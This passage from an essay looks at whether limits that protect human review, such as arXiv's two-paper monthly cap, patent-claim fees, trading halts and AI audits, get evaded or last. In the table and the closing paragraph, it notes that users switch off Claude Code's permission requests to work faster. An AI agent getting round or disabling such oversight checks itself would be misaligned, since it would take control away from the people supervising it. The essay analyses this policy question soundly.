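From 2028, Illinois will instead require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The number of audits depends on the number of developers, so it won't rise when their models produce more. A yearly audit can't stop a particular bad output, but auditors who looked at approval records could find out whether a company's reviewers had time to do their work. A regulator would have trouble seeing this from outside.

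### Who pays for a limit

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the growth of the scientific record to how much time volunteer moderators have instead of how much science people do. She argues that researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Under the limit, someone who finishes four good papers a month would have 24 unposted papers after a year. Rejected submissions count toward the limit too, which penalizes anyone who tries something unusual.

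This is a strong objection for preprints, because a bad paper that nobody reads does little harm. A server could post everything and let readers use their own filters. The objection is weaker for patents or medicines, where an approval given without thought can hurt people who had no part in it. Even there, Naito says the harm avoided has to outweigh the harm the delays cause, and he doesn't claim that it does in any particular field.

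Some limits are also unfair to newcomers. Since January 2026, arXiv has required first-time authors to find an established author in their field to endorse them. Ralph Wijers, the chair of its editorial council, says the aim is mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Jones, 2026). A talented student without contacts faces the same obstacle. The two-paper limit is fairer to newcomers because it applies to famous professors too. Leaving review overloaded wouldn't necessarily help newcomers either, since hurried reviewers may judge authors by their reputation or university.

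Evasion is harder to prevent. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around arXiv's limit by having different co-authors submit, since the limit applies only to the submitter. A group of 50 could send in 100 papers a month. People can also put more into each submission. Naito cites research finding that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept equally broad protection. If a limit halves the number of submissions but each takes twice as long to review, reviewers have just as much work as before.

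### Do limits last?

Heylighen assumes that competition selects for efficiency. If so, such limits should erode, because anyone who adopts one would lose out to rivals who don't, but the record is mixed.

| Limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 | Advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995 |
| US trading halts, 1988 | Still in force, and stopped trading on four days in March 2020 |
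| US limit on claims per patent application, 2007 | The patent office withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge |
| European fees for extra patent claims, 2008 | Still in force |
| SocArXiv's pause on AI papers, 2025 | A permanent policy replaced it after about three months |
| arXiv's limit of two papers a month, 2026 | In force since October |
| Permission requests in Claude Code | Many users turned some or all of them off, and Anthropic began replacing them in August 2026 |

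Competition explains few of the failures in this list. Budget cuts ended the Office of Technology Assessment, which came closest to Toffler's proposal but could only give advice. A legal challenge ended the American limit on patent claims. The use of trading halts has survived decades of fierce competition over speed because no American exchange can gain an advantage by ignoring them. Between halts, where no such rule applies, trading has become much faster, as Heylighen would expect.

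Patent offices can keep their fees because an applicant who wants protection in a country must use the office responsible for it. arXiv has some of the same advantage, since authors want to post where their colleagues read. It would lose that advantage if enough authors moved to a server without limits, but after two months it is too early to look for such a shift.

The prediction fits AI agents best. A programmer can turn off permission requests without asking anyone, and she gets her work done sooner if she does. Her company may also welcome the extra speed, because its competitors' agents aren't waiting for permission either. A limit is more likely to last if the programmer can't switch it off herself and her company's competitors have to follow the same rule.
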